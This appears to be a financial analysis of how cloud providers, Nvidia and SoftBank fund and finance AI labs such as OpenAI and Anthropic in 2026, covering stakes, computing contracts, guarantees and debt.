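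In a shortage, a cloud provider has no more reason than a pension fund to overpay for a lab's shares. In a glut, it could accept shares worth 40 cents for each dollar of computing. The glut case supports the view that strategic investors would keep labs going after financial investors had left. It also somewhat weakens the view that strategic funding is fragile, because a provider short of cash can still supply a lab from data centers it has already built, while a chipmaker has to pay for each new chip it makes.

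However, a glut would also lower the price of computing. If other providers were selling the same capacity for $5 billion, the credits would be worth only $5 billion to the lab and would still cost the provider $4 billion to honor, so there would be little to gain from the deal. The lab also can't use credits to pay salaries or interest. And the $4 billion cost assumes that the capacity already exists. If the provider had to build a data center for the lab, it would bear nearly the whole cost.

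Computing power seemed to be in short supply in late 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as the company installed new AI capacity (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Jassy had a reason to stress demand, since Amazon had spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the past year, but sales growth of 39% at AWS and 48% at Microsoft's Azure supported his claim. Some of that growth came from the labs, so it doesn't prove that other customers would take all the labs' capacity. Other customers could probably absorb what one lab gave up, but perhaps not what several gave up at once.

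### Microsoft and OpenAI

By the end of 2025, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and paid $11.7 billion of it, according to Game Industry Library (2026). Until 2025 it had strong rights over OpenAI's choice of cloud provider. In October 2025 OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company, and Microsoft held about 27% of it after the restructuring. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft sign agreement to restructure OpenAI* reports that OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts.

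Microsoft and OpenAI loosened the terms again in April 2026. Under the amended agreement (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can license them to others too. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, although they still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, but Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI.

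Without exclusivity, Microsoft depends on the $250 billion contract to keep OpenAI's business. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, or about 11%, in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That figure, which includes revenue-share payments as well as computing bills, is more than Microsoft made from any one of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows PC licensing and Surface devices. *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026) puts revenue from OpenAI in the year to June at $24.1 billion. Over those 15 months, Microsoft therefore booked more than two and a half times as much revenue from OpenAI as it had ever promised to invest, though it also had to pay for the computing.

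OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. This is about two months of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI, which is fairly normal for a business customer. If OpenAI took much longer to pay, it would suggest that Microsoft was lending it money through unpaid bills.

### Amazon and Google with Anthropic

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. It bought another $10 billion of non-voting shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, bringing its total investment before Anthropic's listing to $18 billion. When the two companies extended their partnership in April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute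 wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). The capacity runs on current and future generations of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

Amazon also offered Anthropic a credit facility. Anthropic can borrow more of it in stages as Amazon delivers computing, and it expires 30 months after Anthropic goes public, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic can therefore borrow at about the time its computing bills fall due. But if Amazon falls behind on deliveries, Anthropic may get less computing and less credit at the same time.

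Google's contract with Anthropic caps its stake at 15%, and in spring 2026 Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion more, according to Fortune. Anthropic has promised to buy computing worth far more than that, including 5 gigawatts of the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Neither Google nor Amazon, another investor, has an exclusive claim on Anthropic's models. In a statement that GIC (2026) also published, Anthropic called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner" but said that it sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

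### Amazon and OpenAI

Amazon's agreement with OpenAI ties its investment to the most specific commercial terms. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an earlier $38 billion contract with AWS and promised to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. AWS became the only outside cloud allowed to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build and manage teams of AI agents. The two companies also agreed to develop a service on AWS that lets agents remember earlier work, and to make custom models for Amazon's products.

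Amazon's obligation to pay the last $35 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI would have ended if the companies' collaboration agreement had ended, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, which cites GeekWire's reading of the filings. A purely financial investor would have had little reason to ask for that condition. Amazon has since paid in full, so the condition no longer applies.

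The table shows the terms after Anthropic's listing. OpenAI's March round would have diluted Microsoft's stake from 27% to about 23% if Microsoft had bought no shares in it. Amazon's stake in OpenAI is an estimate based on the March valuation.

| | Money invested or committed | Stake | Lab's computing commitment | Chips | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13 billion, plus an unknown amount in March 2026 | 23% or more | $250 billion | Joint work on new designs | Products appear first on Azure |
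| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion | 14.6%, or 23.6% with all notes converted | At least $110 billion | Up to 5 GW of Trainium | None, but AWS is the primary cloud |
| Google and Anthropic | $33 billion | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion | 5 GW of Google's chips | None |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | About 6% | $138 billion | 2 GW of Trainium | Sole outside cloud for Frontier |

In every case, the lab has agreed to spend several times what the provider invested on that provider's services. Amazon's $50 billion could cover only 36% of what OpenAI has agreed to spend with AWS, even if OpenAI spent all of it there. The provider is relying on customers or other investors for the rest, so the common description of these deals as circular is incomplete.

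### Gains on the stakes

Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion at OpenAI's restructuring, roughly ten times what Microsoft had put in. Little of this gain appears in Microsoft's accounts. Because Microsoft has significant influence over OpenAI, it uses the equity method, recording a share of OpenAI's profits or losses instead of the market value of its stake. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft carried all its equity-method investments on its books at only $12.0 billion.

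Under the equity method, Microsoft recorded losses on OpenAI of $4.8 billion before tax in the year to June 2025 and a gain of $6.5 billion in the following year. The gain came mainly from OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft's percentage stake fell, but OpenAI now had more assets, and Microsoft recorded the resulting increase in the value of its share as a gain. Microsoft gained $7.6 billion after tax on OpenAI in the December 2025 quarter and lost about $2.6 billion over the rest of that financial year.

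Amazon's accounts show the opposite pattern. Companies can raise the recorded value of a small private stake whenever someone else buys similar shares at a higher price. Amazon gained $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune reports, before the $50.5 billion markup in the second. Microsoft, whose Anthropic stake is much smaller, reported a $3.2 billion gain in the second quarter (Microsoft, 2026).

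These gains can make a company's profits swing from one period to the next. In the third quarter, Amazon's operating profit was higher than a year before, but its net income fell slightly, mainly because the earlier quarter had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic (Amazon, 2026). Anthropic's listing will probably make the swings larger. At the first day's closing price and the lower of the two published share counts, Amazon's 14.6% stake was worth about $190 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would be a paper loss of $19 billion, slightly more than AWS's operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter.

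### How much of the backlog comes from the labs

A provider's backlog is the revenue it expects from signed contracts it has not yet fulfilled. Microsoft's stood at $625 billion at the end of 2025, more than double its level a year earlier. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed about 45% of it, or $281 billion, to OpenAI. By November 2026 the total had reached $677 billion, according to *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition* (Scott, 2026). If OpenAI had used up about $20 billion of its contracts and signed no new ones, its share would have fallen to about 39%.

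Jassy put AWS's backlog at $578 billion at the end of September, Wallstreetcn (2026) reports. OpenAI's $138 billion and Anthropic's $110 billion would make up about 43% of that if the backlog included both in full. The actual share could be lower, because OpenAI has already used some of its first contract, or higher, because it signed another agreement with AWS in the third quarter.

Providers build data centers to serve this backlog. At the end of June 2026 Microsoft owed $443.5 billion on leases, more than nine-tenths of it due after June 2027, and it has to pay whether or not OpenAI does. If OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would have much less use for the buildings, and it might prefer to keep OpenAI running by charging it less for computing. The lab's promise to buy computing can give the provider a reason to keep supporting the lab, much as sunk costs do in Dewatripont and Maskin's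 model.

### What the competition authorities found

FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their January 2025 report found that the providers received rights to a share of the labs' revenue or profits, along with some consultation and exclusivity rights, and that the labs received discounted computing power. The partners also shared technical and business information that other companies couldn't get, sometimes including plans for new chips.

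Staff saw three possible harms. Other developers might find it harder to get computing and skilled engineers, the labs might find it harder to switch cloud providers, and the providers might learn sensitive facts about their partners' business. The report didn't conclude that any company had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners objected that its discussion of possible harms was speculative, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chairman a few days later.

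The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships and decided that it could not investigate any of them as a merger. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's British sales and market share were too small for Amazon's investment to qualify. Two months later it concluded that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. In the closest case, it decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had never gained actual control, partly because OpenAI had by then become less dependent on Microsoft's computing power.

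Because the CMA stopped at this threshold, it never judged whether the deals harmed competition, and it warned against reading the Microsoft decision as a finding that there were no competition concerns. Newsquawk notes that non-voting shares, which give the provider a financial interest without formal control, have helped such investments stay outside merger review.

The US Justice Department came closer to breaking up one of the partnerships. In its case against Google's search monopoly, it proposed in November 2024 that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic told the court that losing Google as an investor would help OpenAI and Microsoft, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. Anthropic had an interest in that outcome, but its objection suggests that in early 2025 it didn't expect to replace Google's support easily.

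The regulators' concern about lock-in has since become less pressing for the largest labs, mainly because of deals the labs negotiated themselves. OpenAI now buys computing power from Microsoft's rivals, and Anthropic sells its models on three clouds. But a contract for $100 billion of computing can tie a lab to a provider almost as firmly as an exclusivity clause. In July 2025 the CMA recommended an investigation of Amazon and Microsoft in the cloud market, under its newer powers over dominant technology companies.

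### Do the providers pay more than the stakes are worth?

The contracts are good evidence that the providers are buying demand for their cloud services. Amazon made its largest payment to OpenAI conditional on a commercial partnership, and one provider in the FTC's study ranked a cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for investing. The labs' orders are also a large part of the providers' AI business. One analysis traced about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI (reported in Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). A company that depends this much on one customer might well pay extra to keep that customer growing.

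The shares have, however, been very good investments. At the same $1.3 trillion valuation, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $174 billion, against $33 billion invested. These gains don't show what the providers expected in 2019 or 2023, when the labs had little revenue. But the providers got low prices in return for taking that risk, which isn't what one would expect of investors who were overpaying to win orders.

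Lenders have also been willing to finance a lab's computing. The planned $36 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips would let Google sell the chips without investing anything. But the lenders wanted some protection, and Augment reports that Broadcom was to support the chips' later value on the safer part of the debt.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI is the most plausible case of overpayment, because OpenAI was losing so much money and Amazon bought 41% of the March round. A rough estimate of the profit on the computing contract shows how much more Amazon could have justified paying. AWS keeps about 39% of its sales as operating profit. If Amazon earns the same margin on OpenAI's additional $100 billion of orders, spread evenly over eight years, the profit comes to $39 billion, or about $26 billion in today's money at a 10% discount rate.

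If Amazon could have sold most of the capacity to other customers, so that only a fifth of that profit depended on the investment, the investment added about $5 billion in profit. Amazon would then have broken even on its $50 billion if the shares were worth $45 billion. If all of the profit depended on the investment, the shares needed to be worth only $24 billion. Both estimates overstate how much Amazon could afford to overpay, because large customers usually get discounts and OpenAI's use of Trainium starts only in 2027.

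Amazon's Trainium chips might push additionality above a fifth even in a computing shortage. Other customers would have taken Amazon's computing, but few could do as much as OpenAI to prove that Trainium can replace Nvidia's chips. Every customer that accepts Trainium also saves Amazon from paying Nvidia's margins. Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, and it will find buyers more easily if both OpenAI and Anthropic use the chips. OpenAI might not have adapted its software to Trainium without Amazon's investment.

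In 2026, the cloud providers probably didn't pay much more for the labs' shares than they were worth. Financial investors bought Anthropic shares at the same or higher prices, and Amazon had only a modest reason to overpay for OpenAI shares because computing capacity was scarce. The early investments are harder to judge because so few others were offering comparable sums.

A provider would have a much stronger incentive to overfund a lab in a glut, when it has empty data centers and the lab can't meet its commitments. The provider might also help without investing. Microsoft already allows for the "potential renegotiation of commitments" when it estimates its backlog, and it could keep OpenAI supplied by cutting the price or letting it pay later.

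## How Nvidia finances the buyers of its chips

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, up from $4.95 billion in the same period of 2025. It also supports customers without paying upfront, by promising to rent their unsold computing power and guaranteeing their leases. Osmonbekov reports that in October the rental promises to neoclouds came to $32 billion and the guarantees to $118 billion.

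The share purchases equalled about 20% of Nvidia's revenue of $294 billion over those nine months. Nvidia spent slightly more, $61.2 billion, on buying back its own shares. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* puts its free cash flow at $69.9 billion for the first six months. At that rate, nine months would have brought in about $105 billion, less than the $119 billion it spent on the share purchases and buybacks together. Nvidia raised $25 billion from bond investors in June, but it could also have bought back fewer of its own shares, so the investments were easy to afford.

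| Support | Example | Total | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in labs | OpenAI, $30 billion | Nearly $50 billion by August | At once or in instalments |
| Shares in neoclouds | CoreWeave, $2 billion | No separate figure | At once |
| Promises to rent computing power | CoreWeave, $6.3 billion | $32 billion | If the neocloud finds no better customer |
| Guarantees | OpenAI's Ohio campus, $105 billion | $118 billion | If the tenant defaults |

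### Shares in labs and neoclouds

The total for labs comes from Fortune (2026). Nvidia's largest known commitment to a lab is its $30 billion in OpenAI's March round. According to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026), the company had agreed as of late July to invest another $25 billion, subject to conditions. Most of that was due by January 2027.

A lab rarely pays this money directly back to Nvidia. It usually rents chips from a cloud provider, which spends part of the rent on buildings and electricity and keeps part as profit. If a lab spends 60 cents of each invested dollar on computing, and the provider spends 60% of that on Nvidia equipment, Nvidia gets back 36 cents.

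Neoclouds buy the chips themselves, partly with loans that Nvidia's equity investments help them get. Nvidia invested another $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

Nvidia has also profited from the shares. Gains on its holdings came to $23.7 billion in the half-year to July, about a sixth of its pre-tax profit. Part of its reported profit therefore came from its own customers becoming more valuable, as The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* pointed out. Net gains fell to $1.8 billion in the following quarter. A financial investor might have bought the same shares for the earlier gains, so the purchases alone don't show that Nvidia was paying for orders.

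### Promises to rent computing power

Under what Nvidia calls AI cloud agreements, a neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia promises to rent computing power from it. The neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers more. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to buy, until April 2032, any computing power that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion.

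Suppose Nvidia promises a neocloud $2 an hour for the use of a chip. While other customers pay $3, the neocloud sells to them and Nvidia pays nothing. If the market price falls to $1, the neocloud sells to Nvidia for $2, and Nvidia has to use the computing power itself or resell it at a loss. The promise makes lending to the neocloud safer, because lenders know the lowest price its capacity will earn. Nvidia gets the chip sale and, if the neocloud meets certain criteria, a share of its revenue from other customers.

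The promises are small for a company of Nvidia's size. As of July they totalled $36 billion, with no payments due before the financial year that starts in early 2027 and at most $8 billion due in any one of the next four financial years. iNews24 reports that they take effect only after the neocloud has raised the money for its equipment and its data center is running. A neocloud that can't find lenders would therefore get no help from the promises.

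Nvidia has two other commitments that are easy to confuse with these. It has agreed to rent $29 billion of cloud computing for its own research, which it might have done anyway. It has also signed about $20 billion of 15-year data center leases that it expects to hand over to other companies, but it will have to pay the rent itself if no company wants them.

### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports a data center campus on and around a former uranium enrichment site in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer) describes SB Energy as SoftBank-owned. The companies have unusually close ties. SoftBank and Nvidia each own part of OpenAI, which owns part of SB Energy, and Nvidia agreed to put $1.5 billion into SB Energy.

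The guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts of computing, which SB Energy will build in nine phases. Nvidia's obligation for each phase generally begins with that phase's lease, and the first should begin in 2028. Nvidia must pay up to $105 billion in total after certain defaults by OpenAI. The guarantee doesn't cover the whole cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says the support covers parts of the lease and power payments and includes a promise about the property's later value.

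The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares that last promise, a residual value guarantee, to the one behind a car lease. Suppose one phase has a guaranteed value of $12 billion, about the average if the cap is divided by nine. If OpenAI stops paying and SB Energy can get $9 billion from someone else, Nvidia owes $3 billion. The guaranteed value includes the cost of power and transmission as well as the buildings, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*.

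A guarantor can normally claim repayment from the party that defaulted, but a company that has stopped paying rent may not have the money. Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating.

In return, the campus must host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* notes that this keeps AMD and Broadcom chips out of the largest campus in OpenAI's plans. Nvidia also kept an option to extend its support to the rest of the planned 8 gigawatts (Nvidia, 2026).

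Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of equipment on the site. At its gross margin of 75%, even the lower figure would leave about $112 billion after production costs. If OpenAI has a 30% chance of defaulting, and Nvidia would then pay 40% of the cap, the guarantee costs Nvidia $12.6 billion on average. It is therefore worth giving if at least 11% or so of the profit on the first generation depends on it. Later generations could add to that profit, but OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for new chips is weak.

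The guarantee covers land, power and buildings, so OpenAI or its partners still have to find $150 billion or more for the chips. The guarantee can help OpenAI grow faster than its own credit would allow. But if OpenAI defaults, Nvidia pays the landlord, so the guarantee won't give OpenAI cash to keep racing once it is in financial trouble.

### How much of its sales Nvidia could have paid for

When Nvidia announced the guarantee, Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, asked whether the investment or the revenue had come first. In the nine months to October, Nvidia could have funded its own revenue with cash only up to roughly the amount it spent on shares. The Ohio guarantee can hardly have affected sales in that period, because Nvidia gave it only in August and the first phase won't be ready until 2028.

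The table compares several assumptions. Those in the middle rows are guesses that three-quarters of the $58.1 billion went to labs, neoclouds and other companies that use Nvidia's chips, and that half of that money came back to Nvidia as chip orders.

| Assumption | Sales, $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar came back as an order | 58.1 | 20% |
| Three-quarters went to chip users, who spent half on Nvidia's chips | 21.8 | 7% |
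| The same, and the orders attracted an equal sum in loans | 43.6 | 15% |
| As in the second row, but Nvidia would have sold four-fifths of the chips anyway | 4.4 | 1.5% |

Nvidia's revenue was about $146 billion higher than in the same nine months of 2025, while its share purchases were $53 billion higher. Even if all the extra money had returned to Nvidia as revenue, it would explain only 36% of the growth, unless it also helped the recipients borrow more to spend on chips. These estimates are probably too high, because a lab that received money in October had little time to spend it.

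Some groups of customers may depend on Nvidia's financing much more than the average. In the half-year to July, Nvidia sold $72.5 billion of equipment to data center customers other than hyperscalers and added $31 billion to its stakes in private companies, equal to 43% of those sales. Some of that money would have reached Nvidia through hyperscalers instead, since labs rent computing power from them too. But the venture investor Tunguz (2026) noted that sales to hyperscalers grew by 13% in the quarter to July, compared with 25% for other data center customers. Nvidia's support therefore went largely to the faster-growing part of its business.

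Tunguz also counted $581 billion of commitments, guarantees and stakes. Nearly half of that is payments Nvidia has promised to its own suppliers, mostly for memory and manufacturing, so the total is a poor measure of how much Nvidia helps its buyers.

The hyperscalers' spending is the strongest evidence of demand that doesn't depend on Nvidia's financing. Nvidia (2026) told analysts in August that the five largest would spend nearly $800 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Most of that money comes from profitable businesses that Nvidia doesn't fund. But the hyperscalers are building partly for OpenAI and Anthropic, so if the labs lost funding, the hyperscalers would eventually order fewer chips too.

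### Scarce chips and rival chips

The last row of the table may be the most realistic for 2026, because chips were scarce and additionality was therefore probably low. In August, Nvidia called its forecast of 70% growth for the next financial year "a supply-constrained outlook", according to StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* cited high chip rental prices as a sign that labs couldn't get enough chips.

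Nvidia's financing could do more to increase its chip sales as supply catches up with demand. iNews24 reports that Nvidia's supply commitments grew from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October. Nvidia can cancel or postpone some of the orders, but it will need buyers for the rest, and those buyers will need sites with electricity. Nvidia argues that land, power and buildings are becoming the next bottleneck. If so, a guarantee that gets a site built could lead to sales that Nvidia would not otherwise make.

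Nvidia also supports labs and neoclouds because it wants to keep buyers that don't have their own chips. In July, five direct customers owed 70% of the money due to Nvidia, though some of them may be manufacturers that build servers for others. Amazon's own chips give it more room to bargain with Nvidia, but they haven't replaced Nvidia's. Amazon agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia chips over about two years.

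The contracts are clearer evidence of this motive than of a wish to raise this year's sales. Nvidia asked for exclusivity in Ohio when it could already sell all the chips it could make. OpenAI has committed to, or plans to commit to, about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment in total. A site reserved for Nvidia makes it harder for OpenAI to switch to another supplier. This benefit could have high additionality even in a shortage, since Nvidia might not have got the exclusivity without the guarantee.

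### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia denies that the Ohio deal is circular financing, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. The Next Web reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, also told analysts in August that "we're not making loans" and that independent investors make their own assessment of each deal. The lease payments do distinguish the deal from those of Lucent and Nortel, which lent customers money to buy their goods. But Nvidia's guarantee applies only if OpenAI fails to pay, so OpenAI's intention to pay doesn't answer the concern. Investors who rely on the guarantee also have less reason to examine OpenAI's finances.

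Nvidia gives buyers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large orders. Its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the quarter to July, which amounts to about $16 billion of extra credit at that quarter's rate of sales. This helps large, safe companies more than labs, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia is supporting customers who can't afford its chips.

Nvidia also says that another tenant could use the Ohio site if OpenAI left. That is plausible if only OpenAI gets into trouble, but in a general slump many data centers would need tenants at once. The exclusivity might also rule out a tenant that wanted to install other chips.

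Nvidia's best argument is that many labs are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". This also supports part of the case against the company, because it implies that ordinary lenders wouldn't finance sites on this scale on the labs' credit alone. Nvidia has an interest in making its help sound necessary, but OpenAI and SB Energy are unlikely to have agreed to exclusivity for a guarantee they didn't need. This is some of the best available evidence that strategic support lets a lab expand beyond what return-seeking lenders would fund, at least on similar terms.

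A separate plan would rely more on outside investors' money. Nvidia has lined up Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, though in late August they still had to raise it. Nvidia's own investments in infrastructure financiers were much smaller, with $3.3 billion recorded under the equity method in July. The plan will show that financial investors want these assets if outside investors put in most of the $500 billion and bear the losses, but it will be much weaker evidence of that demand if they ask Nvidia to guarantee the chips' later value or the customers' rent.

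### After Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive, announced on November 12, 2026, had no stated connection to the financing deals. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the board's chair attributed it to personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Kress became interim chief executive and told analysts five days later that Nvidia would look closely at a customer's strength and plans before helping finance a data center. Kisner, the analyst who called Nvidia "double exposed", expects her to continue Huang's strategy with slightly more caution.

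The figures from that call don't yet show a change of policy. The promises to neoclouds had fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion since July, but the quarter ended before Huang left, and these promises shrink automatically as other customers use the capacity. Over the same three months, guarantees other than the one for Ohio rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion.

Buybacks may restrict new investments more than Kress's caution does. Nvidia's board had authorized another $227.3 billion of buybacks, and Kress said the company intended to complete them by the end of its 2028 financial year, in January 2028. That would take about $45 billion a quarter, more than twice its buybacks in the quarter to October. Nvidia could afford this if its profits keep growing quickly. If they don't, it will have to choose between buying back shares and investing in its customers, and Kress called returning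 money to shareholders a "super top priority".

Shareholders may not object if Nvidia cuts back on financial support for its customers. Kisner thinks the stock market has rewarded Nvidia's investments, but Fortune reported in August that its financing of customers had weighed on the share price.

### Broadcom, AMD and Google

Other chip suppliers finance their customers in different ways. Broadcom agreed to take Anthropic's notes in place of rent, which is closer to a loan than the Ohio guarantee is. It also supports the later value of Anthropic's Google chips. Broadcom therefore bears the risk that Anthropic doesn't pay or that the chips lose value faster than expected.

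In August 2025 Google promised to cover up to $3.2 billion of the neocloud Fluidstack's obligations at data centers owned by TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company. In return, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for about 14% of TeraWulf. Nvidia has also received warrants from listed companies, and these were worth $824 million in July 2026. Warrants let a supplier gain if the company does well, without putting in cash.

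In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in AI chips, gave its customer OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The arrangement works like a discount that grows with AMD's share price, at the expense of existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

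If Nvidia became more selective, OpenAI wouldn't necessarily get less support, because suppliers compete for the same few labs. AMD or Broadcom might offer a guarantee to win a site that Nvidia had turned down, although neither could easily match a $105 billion guarantee.

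## SoftBank's borrowed stake in OpenAI

SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for about 13% of the company. Nvidia can pay for its stakes out of profit, but SoftBank raised much of this money by borrowing and by selling other investments. Whether SoftBank can keep backing OpenAI therefore depends on its lenders as well as its founder, Masayoshi Son.

### How SoftBank bought 13% of OpenAI

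SoftBank began buying OpenAI shares in September 2024 through Vision Fund 2, one of its technology funds. In March 2025 it promised up to $40 billion more and planned to pass $10 billion of that on to other investors, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). It paid $7.5 billion of its own $30 billion that April and the rest in December. Together with about $4.6 billion of other purchases, this gave it roughly 11% of OpenAI.

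SoftBank got a much smaller share of OpenAI for its next $30 billion. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The March 2026 round diluted SoftBank's 11% stake to about 9.4% (11% × 730/852), and its new shares added 3.5%. SoftBank nearly doubled its total investment but raised its stake by only two percentage points.

SoftBank paid $64.6 billion for 13% of OpenAI, an average valuation of about $500 billion. The lower prices of its earlier purchases kept that average down. Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, reports that at the end of September SoftBank valued the shares it had bought for $54.6 billion at $99.6 billion. It paid the last $10 billion in October.

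### Where the money came from

SoftBank sold its entire Nvidia stake in October 2025 for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings* puts SoftBank's sales of Nvidia, T-Mobile and Deutsche Telekom shares at $21.3 billion over nine months. SoftBank raised another $15.9 billion against assets such as its shares in Arm, the chip designer. Narioka and Brown's *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet* reports that the group also took on $27 billion of extra debt in the last quarter of 2025.

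In 2026 SoftBank used a short-term loan to invest in OpenAI, then looked for longer-term money. Five banks agreed in March to lend it up to $40 billion for a year without collateral, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). On April 1 and again on July 1, SoftBank borrowed $10 billion under this agreement and invested the same amount in OpenAI.

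SoftBank repaid the remaining $25.9 billion in September, six months early. By then it had signed a $10 billion loan tied to its OpenAI shares and an $11.87 billion two-year loan from about 20 banks. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reports that it was also considering selling $10 billion to $20 billion of junk bonds (bonds with low credit ratings). The two new loans equalled 84% of what it repaid, so SoftBank had mostly replaced that debt with loans due later.

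A stake bought with debt is expensive to hold. At an assumed interest rate of 6%, $30 billion of debt costs $1.8 billion a year, and OpenAI, which loses money, pays no dividends to cover it. SoftBank has to find the interest elsewhere until it can sell some of its OpenAI shares. It also has fewer other assets left to sell. In February, the capital markets publication IFR valued SoftBank's portfolio of listed shares at $30 billion and noted that selling more of them would leave SoftBank even more exposed to OpenAI.

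### A loss once the gains paused

SoftBank lost 768 billion yen (about $4.8 billion) in the half-year to September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円* (2026). A year earlier it had made a record first-half profit of 2.92 trillion yen, including an investment gain of 2.16 trillion yen on OpenAI. It had no gain on OpenAI in the 2026 half-year because it still valued the company at the March price.

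OpenAI's November round could restore the gains. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 13% of OpenAI would be worth roughly $160 billion, about $50 billion more than at the March price. SoftBank had a reason to accept a higher price when it bought into that round, because it would raise the recorded value of the shares SoftBank already owned, though SoftBank didn't set the price alone.

Much of the loss came from SoftBank's data center plans. The company recorded a $3.7 billion loss after changing its orders for power-generation equipment in the United States. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) reports that finance chief Yoshimitsu Goto said SoftBank had rushed to secure equipment that was in short supply.

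### The loan tied to OpenAI's shares

A subsidiary of Vision Fund 2 signed the $10 billion loan on August 5, 2026. *软银集团100亿美元贷款协议* (赛道趋势合集, 2026) names Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and Apollo as the lead lenders. All except Apollo had also provided the March bridge loan. *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (Semafor, 2026) points out that SoftBank was borrowing against a stake it had bought partly with money from many of the same lenders.

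The collateral for the loan is the subsidiary's cash account. Singh found that SoftBank had not formally pledged its OpenAI shares, though press reports commonly described them as the collateral. If the value of the OpenAI shares named in the agreement falls far enough, the subsidiary must add cash or repay the loan.

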